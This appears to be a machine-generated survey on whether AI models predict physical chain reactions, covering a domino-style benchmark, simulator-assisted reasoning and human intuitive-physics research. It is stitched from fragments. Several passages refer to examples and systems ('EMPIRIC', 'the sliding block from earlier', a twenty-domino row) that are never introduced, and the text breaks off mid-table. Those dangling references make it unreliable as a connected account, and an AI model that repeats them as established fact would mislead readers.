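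Learned models may fail most in unfamiliar cases. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* proposes that generated video departs from the true motion mainly where the training data contains few similar states and actions. To test this, the researchers trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 simulated tasks. If they are right, an agent could check how much similar training data there is and switch to a physics engine or an experiment when there is little. It would also mean that a model's accuracy on common scenes is a poor guide to its accuracy on rare ones.

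Such tests need many runs, because the generator's output is partly random. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will get all of five runs right about a third of the time. With 100 runs per setting, the estimate would be accurate to about eight percentage points, enough to show roughly where the outcome changes.

Researchers can also train a probe to read an object's mass from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change those activations while keeping the input frames the same. If the predicted outcome changed in the same direction and by the same amount as it does when the mass is changed in a physics engine, the model would have something that works like a mass setting.

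## Can language models work out how a chain reaction ends?

Language models can predict much of a chain reaction from a picture, but they are unreliable about steps that could easily go either way. On DominoBench, a picture test that Ferrara published in November 2026, the best models were right about such steps 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most strong models score above 80 per cent when the question includes the calculation that decides the outcome. Models can also improve by running a simulation, as long as the simulated scene matches the real one.

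DominoBench has 854 drawings of simulated scenes. In each one, a person labelled A pushes a ball, which sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, and the model has to predict who dies. Anyone touched by a moving solid object dies. The scenes form 427 pairs, and the two scenes in a pair differ in one quantity, such as the width of a pit. The difference is one to three steps, usually of a quarter of a grid square. It changes whether one person, the "deciding person", dies and leaves everyone else's fate the same.

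| Mechanism | What happens | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | The ball rolls off a drop above a person | Where the ball's path crosses the person's position |
| Pit | The ball reaches a gap with a person crouching in it | Whether the ball's centre is still above the far corner when the ball touches it |
| Pendulum | The ball strikes a hanging stone | How far the stone swings |
| Recess | A notched ball rolls over a head that sticks out of the floor | Whether the notch faces down at that moment |
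| Seesaw | A ball drops into a bucket, with spikes under the same arm | Whether the ball outweighs the counterweight |
| Dominoes | A row falls towards a person or another ball | Whether the gaps are shorter than the dominoes, and how far the last one reaches |
| Jump | A ramp launches the ball towards a wall with a person behind it | Whether the ball gets over the wall, and where it lands |

Each outcome follows from a short calculation. If the stone on a pendulum of length L leaves the collision at speed v, it rises by h = v²/2g and swings sideways by √(L² − (L − h)²). With L = 3 squares and v = 4 squares per second, it swings 2.06 squares, far enough to hit a person 2 squares away but not one 2.25 squares away. At 3.8 squares per second, it would miss both.

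The recess leaves even less room for error, because a ball with a radius of 0.6 squares turns 24 degrees for every quarter square it rolls, and the head is safe only if the notch is within about 16 degrees of straight down.

### Checks on the scenes

Ferrara's program builds the scenes in pymunk, a two-dimensional physics engine. It rejects a scene if anything moves before the push, or if the push doesn't set off at least three mechanisms. It then repeats the simulation with time steps half as long and twice as many solver passes, with friction 10 per cent lower and higher, and with slightly more bounce. It rejects the scene if any of these changes alters what happens to anyone. The outcomes therefore depend on the quantity that differs within the pair, but not on modest changes in the engine's settings.

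The short calculation for the mechanism that decides the outcome must also match the simulation in both scenes. Ferrara removed 73 of the original 500 pairs because, in those pairs, an object killed someone without visibly touching the drawn figure.

### The seesaw pair

In the seesaw pair described earlier, the bucket is on the left arm, above a person labelled C. The wooden ball has a radius of 0.5 squares and comes to rest 4.35 squares from the pivot:

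mass = 0.6 × π × 0.5² ≈ 0.47

turning effect = 0.47 × 4.35 ≈ 2.05

When the stone counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the empty seesaw holds its left arm up with a turning effect of 1.85. The ball's turning effect is larger, so the seesaw tips and the spikes kill C.

Widening the counterweight to 1.50 squares adds 2.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.31 units of mass. The ball's turning effect exceeded the seesaw's by only 0.20, so the added mass cancels the difference if it sits more than about 0.65 squares from the pivot. The counterweight is at the end of a three-square arm. If its outer edge stays where it was, the seesaw's turning effect rises to about 2.36, the ball can't tip it, and C lives.

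Without hints, Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but predicted the opposite of what happened to C in both scenes. With the calculation written out, it predicted both outcomes correctly.

### Results without hints

The table shows how often models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) were right. Some answered all 854 scenes, and others only a subset of 124. A pair of scenes counts as fully right only if the model correctly predicts every person's fate in both.

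| Model | Scenes | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Pairs fully right, no hint | Pairs fully right, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 854 | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 854 | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 854 | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 854 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 854 | 60% | 85% | 16% | 45% |
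| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 854 | 59% | 82% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 854 | 57% | 86% | 15% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 124 | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 124 | 69% | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 124 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 124 | 62% | 90% | 18% | 58% |

On the smaller set of 124 scenes, each deciding-person score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 72 per cent and GPT-6-Astra scored 70 per cent, so the results don't show whether either is better or worse than Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2.

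The four Claude models that answered every scene were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time about people whose fate was the same in both scenes of a pair, but had more trouble with the person whose fate differed. In 50 to 69 per cent of pairs, they gave identical answers to both scenes, so they were wrong about that person in one of them.

The two GPT-6 models did better. They reached 75 per cent on the deciding person, which requires getting that person right in both scenes of at least half the pairs. They got only about 40 per cent of pairs fully right, so in at least a tenth of pairs they were wrong only about somebody else.

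Ferrara also asked for the probability that each person would die. In most scenes, the four Claude models put the deciding person's probability of dying at 80 per cent or more, or at 20 per cent or less, but these confident predictions were right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time. A robot couldn't use these probabilities to decide when to check a prediction before acting.

### Four levels of hint

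Ferrara asked the same questions with increasing amounts of help, starting a new conversation each time:

- **No hint.** The instructions already ask the model to work through the chain and check any quantity that could matter.
- **Reminder.** The model should consider quantitative details that could change the outcome.
- **Pointer.** The hint identifies the deciding step. For the seesaw, it asks whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
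- **Calculation.** The hint gives the formula and the values it needs, but not the answer.

A text-only version replaces the picture with a written description and exact coordinates. If models fail because they misread the drawing, they should do better on this version. The table gives accuracy on the deciding person for the three Claude models that took every version of the 124-scene test.

| Model | Input | No hint | Reminder | Pointer | Calculation |
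|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Picture | 59% | 60% | 65% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Text | 64% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Picture | 58% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Text | 60% | 66% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picture | 57% | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 60% | 53% | 61% | 79% |

Exact coordinates raised the unaided scores by at most five percentage points. That gain may not be real, because Claude Opus 5.5's score rose by chance from 59 to 67 per cent when Ferrara repeated the unaided picture test.

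The pointer also made little difference for Opus and Haiku, but it probably helped Sonnet. Sonnet's score rose by 15 points with pictures and 10 with text, and on a separate set of 38 scenes it rose from 58 to 82 per cent. Part of Sonnet's difficulty seems to be identifying which step matters.

Ferrara didn't test the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models with the pointer or the text-only version, so the evidence that reading the picture isn't the main obstacle comes largely from Claude models. The models with the best unaided scores might fail for other reasons.

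The smallest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, gained little even from the calculation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 47 to 54 per cent on the full set. Several larger ones, with around 30 billion parameters, rose from about 50 per cent to 76–79 per cent.

### Pendulums, jumps and dominoes

The calculation raised the GPT-6 models' accuracy to between 92 and 98 per cent on ledges, pits, recesses and seesaws. Their overall gain was small because they got worse at pendulums and jumps. The table shows accuracy on the deciding person before and after the full hint, across all 854 scenes.

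| Model | Pendulum | Jump | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 65% → 55% | 93% → 72% | 49% → 62% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 67% → 60% | 91% → 74% | 52% → 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 52% → 93% | 59% → 75% | 52% → 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% → 68% | 70% → 72% | 49% → 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52% → 61% | 68% → 71% | 54% → 95% |

Ferrara points out that the pendulum and jump calculations branch. In a jump, for example, the model first has to work out whether the ball clears the wall. If it does, the model has to find where the ball lands. If it doesn't, the ball may still roll over the top, depending on the angle at which it hits the corner.

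This explains why the hint is hard to follow, but not why it would lower the accuracy of a model that was already right 93 per cent of the time. With the hint, all seven OpenAI and Claude models that answered the full set scored between 71 and 75 per cent on jumps, whatever they had scored without it. Something in the hint may lead them all to the same mistake, although similar scores don't prove that they failed on the same scenes.

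The hint for dominoes is that one reaches the next only if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall. With this hint, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored 97 per cent, far above the GPT-6 models. One possible reason is that a stronger model does not strictly apply the rule, since a real domino that barely reaches its neighbour may not topple it.

Ferrara combines the seven mechanisms into a DominoScore from 0 to 100, which rewards accuracy above 50 per cent and heavily penalizes failure on any one mechanism. Pendulums and jumps carry 55 per cent of the weight because the four Claude models made the most errors on them with the full hint. GPT-6.1-Sol scores 40 with or without the calculation, while GPT-5.6-Sol scores 11 without it and 67 with it. Ranking the models by their scores with the calculation therefore puts GPT-5.6-Sol well ahead, even though GPT-6.1-Sol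 predicts better without help.

### Is calculation the missing ability?

Ferrara concludes that the models fail at the "quantitative step" because they can use the deciding number when they have it but don't produce it themselves. The results fit this, but the last hint supplies a method, a formula and its input values together, and a still picture cannot show some of those values. A model might know how to calculate a pendulum's swing and fail only because it doesn't know how fast the ball arrives.

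A model could estimate some of these speeds. In the seesaw scene, the first ball starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls down a slope 2.25 squares high. For a disc that rolls without slipping, energy conservation gives

v = √(1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × 2.25) ≈ 5.6 squares per second

If the ball doesn't bounce where the slope meets the level floor, it loses about a tenth of that speed at the bend. A model that left out this loss would overestimate the speed by more than the 5 per cent that changed the outcome of the pendulum example. Other values in the hints, such as the safe range of angles for the notch, came from running the simulator, so the picture and rules alone don't supply them.

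Ferrara didn't measure how well the models estimate such quantities. Giving some models only the speeds and others only the formula would show which of the two they lack.

The models also had no working tools, so they couldn't write a program to check their calculations or simulate the scene. Ferrara didn't test people either, and cites only evidence that people predict similar scenes from video better than vision models do. Most people would probably struggle to judge by eye whether a ball has turned 164 or 140 degrees past a whole number of turns, so the low scores don't show that models lack an ability people have.

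The style of the drawings may matter too. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators on sketches of a ball rolling down ramps into one of three buckets. Turning the sketches into realistic photographs without changing the layout raised the accuracy of Google's Veo 3.1 from 41 to 59 per cent. DominoBench uses plain line drawings, and nobody knows whether more realistic pictures would also help language models. Giving the Claude models exact coordinates had only a small effect, which suggests that the benefit would be limited.

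*BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026) also tests how well models predict motion from one picture. Their accuracy fell as the prediction period grew from one second to five, because small early errors accumulated and there were more successive collisions. GPT-5.5 did best overall. Some models predicted the balls' final positions fairly well even though they were poor at identifying which collisions had happened.

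### Running a simulation instead

A language model can leave the physics to a simulator. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) connected language models to the physics simulator MuJoCo. A small model turned a written question into a scene description, MuJoCo simulated the scene, and a program added the result to the question as a sentence, such as "Two baseballs take the same time to hit the ground". A larger language model then answered the question.

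Without the simulation, GPT-3 correctly answered 38.2 per cent of questions about falling, sliding and colliding objects when the prompt included a few worked examples. With the simulation, it answered 84.2 per cent correctly. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, improved from 68.6 to 99.1 per cent.

When the researchers reversed the simulation results, GPT-3's accuracy dropped to 39.6 per cent, about what it scored with no simulation, so the benefit depended on the results being right. Setting up the scenes was unusually easy because the small model had trained on 200,000 pairs of questions and scene descriptions made from templates for the same tasks, and because the questions compared two objects instead of asking whether one quantity passed a threshold.

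In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) had seven models each run their own experiments in 105 ready-made MuJoCo scenes, using 26 tools for applying forces, advancing time and reading positions. Tasks included finding the hollow sphere by watching how two spheres roll, and measuring a friction coefficient. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the number of rounds it could use.

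More rounds helped some models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.5 per cent with five rounds to 66.7 per cent with 20, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 50 per cent. Models answered too early, stopped the simulation before anything useful had happened, or put the wrong measured value into a formula. In one case, a model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide, but it read the slope's current angle and submitted that.

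Chan and colleagues blame the models' errors more on the long experimental procedures than on the physics. Their results only partly support this. All seven models did worse on hard scenes with one physical concept than on hard scenes with several, although both kinds need long procedures. The single-concept scenes include ladders, torque and angular momentum, so their topics may have been harder. Strict grading explains few of the errors, because the researchers found 150 answers that the grader should have accepted, compared with 2,940 runs.

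*Asking the World* by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) goes further, because its agent has to build the simulation from a video. The agent, which uses Gemini 3 Flash, tracks the objects, chooses whether to model each one as rigid, soft or fluid, and fits the physical parameters to the video. It then answers questions by experimenting on the simulation, for example by removing a billiard ball and running it again.

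The table compares it with GPT-5.5 and with the same model answering directly. CLEVRER consists of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and ContPhy covers fluids, cloth and other materials.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Gemini 3 Flash with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 34.3% | 67.2% | 80.8% |
| ContPhy | 42.5% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| Real videos | 33.3% | 43.3% | 71.7% |

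The gain over the same model is large in every test. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less fair because GPT-5.5 saw only eight frames of each video. The 71.7 per cent figure also has a margin of error of about 11 points, since there were only 60 real videos. On ContPhy questions about what would have happened under different conditions, GPT-5.5 alone beat the simulation by 6.5 points. A simulation should be most useful for these questions, so its model of the materials may have been wrong in ways that only showed up when the conditions changed.

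The simulator can also be learned. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared a video generator with step-by-step reasoning in words. With Gemini 3 Pro, generating a video was 10 points more accurate on questions about what would happen if a fluid scene were changed. But reasoning in words did better on questions about objects' properties, by 27 points for bouncing balls.

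### Errors in the scene and errors in the calculation

A simulation can correct a language model's arithmetic, but not a wrong description of the scene. In the seesaw pair, the ball's turning effect is only 11 per cent greater than the seesaw's. The ball's mass depends on the square of its radius, so a program that measured the radius as 0.47 squares instead of 0.50 would wrongly predict that C survives, even if every later step were exact.

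Such a system can fail at describing the scene, computing the motion, or interpreting the result. DominoBench's text-only version removes only part of the first problem, because it supplies exact positions but the model still has to decide which forces and properties matter. Ferrara cites a study of written physics problems in which errors came more often from modeling a problem than from solving it.

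Building a scene from observations is harder than building one from a description. *4DCodeBench* (2026) explains that many different scenes might satisfy a text description, while code written from a video has to match one particular event. "A row of dominoes falls" is easy to simulate, but a robot needs to simulate the specific row on its table.

Coding agents have become good at turning pictures into accurate programs. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a picture and an instruction and asked them to write a program that draws a video of the solution. On 500 visual tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 0.92 out of 1, while the best video generator scored 0.67. Most tasks involved finding, measuring or rearranging visible shapes, not predicting physics, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can read a scene than that they can simulate it. Still, it suggests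 that such an agent could measure a DominoBench drawing precisely enough to simulate it.

An existing engine, like the one EMPIRIC's agent used, does most of the computation. *WorldSolver* (2026) tests the harder case, in which the program provides the scene and the agent must write the solver that moves everything. Its 168 tasks require the agent to choose a physical model, turn it into equations and implement them. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a simulation that runs without errors and looks plausible, so the benchmark checks physical behaviour separately from appearance.

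A language model still has to interpret the output of a correct simulation. In the PhysMent failures, the models had a correct engine and a correct scene but still submitted the wrong number. For the example row of twenty dominoes and a glass, a two-second rollout produces about 15,000 numbers. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that language models reason better about events than about raw tables of numbers, and learns programs that extract the events. In the domino example, such a program might report that domino 20 touched the glass and that the glass left the table.

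## When is step-by-step simulation the wrong tool?

Step-by-step simulation is the wrong tool when a simpler fact settles the outcome, or when the agent knows too little about the scene to set one up. For instance, removing two neighbouring dominoes from the example row leaves a 75 mm gap, which a 48 mm domino can't reach across. The row stops falling there whatever the friction and restitution, so the agent can predict the outcome by comparing the two lengths instead of running a simulation.

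People can see this at a glance. In less obvious cases, psychologists disagree about whether people simulate what will happen or use shortcuts, and their experiments help show what each method is good for.

### A physics engine in the head

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine". Like the engine in a video game, it moves a three-dimensional model of the scene forward in small steps, but more roughly. Because people see positions only approximately, the mental engine runs the scene several times from slightly different starting states, producing a sample of what might happen.

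To test the idea, the researchers built a model around an ordinary physics engine and added three numbers. One sets how far each block's assumed position may be from its true position. Another sets the size of unseen disturbances, such as a breeze or a bump. The third is the assumed ratio between the masses of heavy and light blocks. When the question is whether a tower will fall, the model's answer is an average over K runs:

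answer = (1/K) × Σ (share of the blocks that fall in run i)

In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. Their average ratings correlated with the model's answers at 0.92. The model fit best with position errors of about a fifth of a block's shorter side and disturbances the size of a light tap. Simulating each tower from its exact positions, without the uncertainty, lowered the correlation to 0.64. One tower stood in the exact simulation, but almost every slightly altered copy fell, and people rated it among the least stable.

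Four more experiments changed the question or the scene. The table compares the full model with a version that leaves something out.

| Question | Full model | Reduced model | What the reduced model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in mass |
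| Which way will that tower fall? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in mass |
| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |

The groups were small, with ten people in several of the experiments, and the researchers chose the uncertainty settings that best fitted the first experiment. But the same settings also fitted the second experiment well. Formulas based on visible features, such as a tower's height, fitted less well, even though the researchers adapted them to each experiment.

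Davis and Marcus (2014) point out in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* that a physics engine and an equation can give the same answer, so a simulation model can match people's answers even if they don't run a simulation. Response times can sometimes show which method people used. In an older experiment by Schwartz and Black, people had to predict whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another. Someone who imagines the gears turning should take longer when they have further to turn, while someone who compares the distances along the two rims should take about the same time in every case. The results largely fitted these predictions. Realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the motion, and schematic ones encouraged them to compare distances.

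### People and machines on the same scenes

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared people with computer models on 1,200 simulated videos of eight kinds of scene, including falling towers, draped cloth and dominoes. About 100 people judged each kind. They watched the first 1.5 seconds of each video and predicted whether a red object would eventually touch a yellow one. In the domino scenes, the answer depended on how the objects were arranged and angled. Half of the scenes ended in contact, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

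The table also includes a newer result from *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested Meta's V-JEPA 2 on the same scenes. The overall figures for 2021 are averages over the eight kinds of scene.

| Who or what predicted | Input | Domino scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 69% | 75% |
| DeiT, a vision network (2021) | Video | 66% | 64% |
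| DPI-Net, an object network (2021) | Exact positions | 72% | 71% |
| V-JEPA 2 (2026) | Video | 58% | 73% |

DPI-Net approached human accuracy because it received the exact position of every object, and Bear and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for the video models was seeing the scene. Those models did no better when their own predictions of the future were added to the frames they had seen, so their correct answers probably came from clues in the opening 1.5 seconds. On dominoes alone, the 2021 results are too uncertain to rank the two networks against each other or against people.

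By 2026, V-JEPA 2 almost matched people overall, but not on dominoes. It scored 58 per cent on 150 domino scenes, with a margin of error of about eight points, so it may be little better than guessing. DINOv2, a network that processes each frame separately, scored 57.5 per cent on the same scenes, which suggests that motion information added almost nothing to V-JEPA 2's score there. But on scenes with objects linked together, V-JEPA 2 scored 12 points higher than people.

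The model and the people also made different mistakes. V-JEPA 2's majority answer over eight training runs differed from the human majority on 26 per cent of scenes, while two halves of the human group differed on only 5 per cent. Individual people are less consistent than that 5 per cent suggests, because averaging about fifty answers hides most of their differences. Still, two halves of the model's runs agreed with each other much better than the model agreed with people.

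Li and colleagues think V-JEPA 2 relies more on regularities in its visual input than on simulation. Their test can't show whether the model is able to simulate, because they trained a separate classifier on its encoder's output and never had the model predict how the scene would unfold. They acknowledge that it may contain something like a simulation that this method doesn't use.

In some Physion scenes, people did worse than chance. Many of these showed an object on the brink of falling, where a slight change at the start would have reversed the outcome. People may have correctly judged what usually happens in such scenes but been wrong about the particular ones they saw. A noisy mental simulation would make the same mistake. DPI-Net received exact positions, and its predictions on these scenes did not correlate with people's.

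### Five cases that don't suit simulation

Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, argue that simulation works best when the task is to predict what happens next, the information is complete, there is a good theory of the materials, and the range of sizes and times isn't extreme. They describe twelve varied difficulties that arise when these conditions aren't all met.

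In the first case, someone violently shakes a closed box of 28 dominoes. To simulate this, a physics engine has to track 28 bodies, check up to 378 pairs for contact and needs the box's exact motion. But we can predict that the dominoes are still inside just from the rule that an object in a closed container stays there. The rule also works when simulation is impossible because nobody knows what happened to the container. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in the wrong city, a shirt packed inside is still there.

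The container rule holds only while the box stays shut and in one piece. It therefore leaves one physical question, which is whether the lid can withstand the forces of hard shaking. An agent might answer that with a bound, by comparing the strength of the latch with the hardest blow the contents could deliver.

In another example, a tool is balanced at the edge of a scaffold above someone's head. That person could simulate the fall several times with random variations, see that the tool never hits them, and wrongly conclude that they are safe. EMPIRIC used 16 rollouts to score a plan. If the tool misses in all 16, the chance of a hit could still be as high as 17 per cent. Random sampling is a poor way to find an outcome that is unlikely but serious. Stepping aside is easy and doesn't require an estimate.

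Simulating a die roll is difficult because even a tiny change in the throw can affect which face lands up. An engine can therefore produce a convincing animation and still be unable to predict a real throw. It is more useful to infer from the die's symmetry that each face has a one in six chance. Exact simulation can also produce outcomes that are too unstable to happen in practice. Davis and Marcus cite a test in which seven engines all predicted that three spheres, dropped exactly on top of one another, would form a stack. Randomly varying the starting positions, as Battaglia and colleagues' model does, would correct this mistake because slightly misaligned spheres roll off.

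The most extreme case is an observer who looks at Polaris, the North Star, and then closes their eyes. Light from Polaris takes 433 years to arrive, but an eyelid is about a millimetre thick. A simulation with equal steps short enough to capture the eyelid would need about 4 × 10²¹ of them. (Davis and Marcus estimate 10²⁰, which is too low.) A simulation could instead skip the empty space and compute only the moments when something happens to the light. But then most of the reasoning goes into choosing those moments, and anyone who can choose them already knows that the eyelid blocks the star.

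If two towers of blocks, A and B, stand well apart and someone drops another block on A, an onlooker knows at once that B is unaffected. A basic physics engine still recalculates the forces in both towers at every step. This is a version of the frame problem. Many engines, including Box2D, reduce the computation by letting resting bodies "sleep" until something disturbs them. The engine still has to simulate the collapse of tower A to determine whether any block reaches tower B, whereas an agent might rule that out from the distance between the towers.

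Some of Davis and Marcus's objections have weakened in the decade since they made them. Systems such as Galileo and EMPIRIC infer an object's properties from its behaviour by simulating many candidate values, though Davis and Marcus list this among the tasks that simulation suits poorly. They also argue that setting up and interpreting a simulation takes a different kind of reasoning, and EMPIRIC supports this point because it leaves both jobs to a language model.

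### Judgments that break the rules of simulation

People can do well on one question and badly on another even when the physics is the same, which suggests that they don't use one mental engine for everything. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum. People are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the bob, but when they have to draw its path, many draw entirely the wrong shape. People also make basic errors about balance beams, although the physics is the same as for a tower of blocks.

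Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021), in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, looked for judgments that no simulation could produce, however noisy. A simulation keeps a record of every object, moves the whole scene forward together, and gives probabilities that are consistent with one another. People departed from all three in their experiments:

- They lost track of objects. With ten objects in a scene, they often didn't notice when one or two appeared or disappeared.
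- They put events in the wrong order, although the order affected what happened next.
- They rated two events together as more likely than one of those events on its own. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

The third result, that people rated a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, is the hardest to reconcile with simulation. Suppose a marble might roll into the domino row, and the glass might fall for that reason or another. If the glass falls in 40 out of 100 rollouts, then "the marble hits the row and the glass falls" can be true in at most 40. A person who used only a few rollouts, with new ones for each question, might sometimes rate the combination higher by chance, but these differences would cancel out over many people. Davis and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, report that the error appeared with one moving object or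 many, in still pictures and videos, and with several wordings of the question.

Losing track of objects is less damaging to the theory, because people have limited memory and a mental engine might leave some objects out. People might also get events in the wrong order if they simulate separate parts of a scene at different times. But both explanations mean abandoning the idea that people simulate the complete scene.

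### Simulating less

In response to these findings, *Partial Mental Simulation Explains Fallacies in Physical Reasoning* proposes that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. This could produce the conjunction fallacy. A person asked only about the glass may leave the marble out and see no reason for the glass to fall. If the question mentions the marble, the person includes it and sees how it could bring down the row. The partial simulation model fitted people's judgments very well on scenes that built on those in Ludwin-Peery's earlier work on the fallacy.

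An artificial agent could also save a lot of computation this way. If a room contains 500 objects and only the 22 bodies around the domino row matter, the number of possible pairs falls from 124,750 to 231. But the agent then needs a way to tell which objects matter, and simulation can't easily provide one, because if the agent leaves out the marble, running more rollouts won't reveal the mistake.

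A mental engine could also simplify shapes. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that people estimate how mass is distributed in an irregular object by assuming a simpler shape, which would explain some errors in predicting how such objects move. Simplifying a domino loses nothing because it is already a box, but treating a wine glass as a cylinder could misplace its centre of mass and change the prediction of whether it tips.

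An agent can also save effort by running only a few rollouts. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people used about three to seven per judgment, based on how much their answers varied when they saw the same tower again. This is often enough. If the row falls in 90 per cent of the possible starting states, the majority of five rollouts is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If it falls in only 60 per cent, the majority is wrong 32 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore start with a few rollouts and run more only if they disagree.

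People may also stop simulating when another method is easier. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that they do so when a simulation would take too much time and precision. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched most of their answers. But in scenes where the obstacles forced the ball to reach one target first, whatever its path, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

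*A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation and heuristics in one theory because simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's behaviour in demanding or unfamiliar situations. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* raises a similar possibility for materials that are hard to simulate.

A theory that people switch between simulation and shortcuts is believable but harder to test. Unless it specifies in advance when people will switch, it can explain a good fit as simulation and a bad fit as a shortcut. Davis and colleagues make this complaint about noisy simulation in general. People may instead use rules throughout. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that rules could be as flexible as simulation if they described general physical behaviour rather than particular kinds of scene.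 The experiments support a mixture of methods more strongly than they support any one account of when people use each.

### When a bound is enough

An artificial agent can first check whether the outcome is decided by a bound, meaning a limit that holds whatever the unknown details are, and run a rollout only if it isn't. The reach of a domino is one such limit, and conservation of energy gives another. Designers can use this approach without settling how people predict outcomes.

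Suppose a one-kilogram jug stands at the end of the row in place of the glass. Its centre of mass is 10 cm above the table and 5 cm in from the edge of its base, so tipping it over takes about 116 millijoules. Each of the twenty ten-gram dominoes can lower its centre of mass by at most 20.25 mm, from standing upright to lying flat. Together they can release

20 × 0.01 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.02025 m ≈ 40 millijoules

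A brisk flick of the first domino might add another two. The row therefore can't topple the jug, whatever the gaps, friction or restitution. The robot needs only rough estimates of the weights and sizes to work this out.

The same calculation can't predict whether the dominoes will tip a 200-gram glass with its centre of mass 6 cm up and 3 cm in from the edge of its base. Tipping it takes only about 14 millijoules. The dominoes release more than that, but they lose much of it to collisions and friction. Because the calculation gives only an upper bound on the energy that reaches the glass, the robot needs a rollout to predict the outcome.

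A bound is also least helpful close to its limit. If only one domino is missing from the example row, the gap is 47.5 mm wide, half a millimetre less than a domino's reach. The falling domino would hit the next one 7 mm above the table. The earlier single-blow formula, which assumes that the dominoes' feet don't move, predicts that the next domino gets more than enough energy to fall. But holding its foot still during such a low blow would take a friction coefficient of about 24. On a real table, the blow would probably push the foot forward instead of tipping the domino over. An agent could predict this only with a model that lets the feet slip.

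### Formulas in place of time steps

Even when the agent has to compute the motion, it may not need small time steps. For the sliding block from earlier, one formula replaces about 31 steps of 1/60 of a second. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole scenes. It reconstructs objects from a video, fits a formula to each stretch of smooth motion, and treats collisions as instant changes of velocity between those stretches. This avoids errors caused by the length of the time step and makes it easier to fit masses and friction to a long video.

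An explicit model isn't always more accurate, even for prediction. On CLEVRER, the test with videos of colliding objects, GPT-5.5 was 19 points better than PhysMind at predicting what would happen next. PhysMind still answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly, more than twice the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the vision-language model inside it, and it beat GPT-5.5 by 19 points on questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

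PhysMind had much more trouble with hidden properties. In Physion++, a follow-up to Physion, the outcome depends on mass, friction or bounciness, which the model has to infer from how the objects move. On 384 of its scenes, PhysMind was right 59.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 58.1 per cent, while random guessing scored 49 per cent. A difference of 1.5 points on so few scenes could easily be due to chance. Replacing time steps with formulas removes one source of error, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimated masses.

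Formulas work better for balls and blocks that move freely between brief collisions than for dominoes that lean on one another. Van Leeuwen's formulas cover a row of evenly spaced dominoes that don't slip, but simulating in small time steps is the practical choice for a row with uneven gaps on a slippery table.

### How an agent might choose

The table puts the options roughly in order of cost.

| What the agent finds | What it can do | Example |
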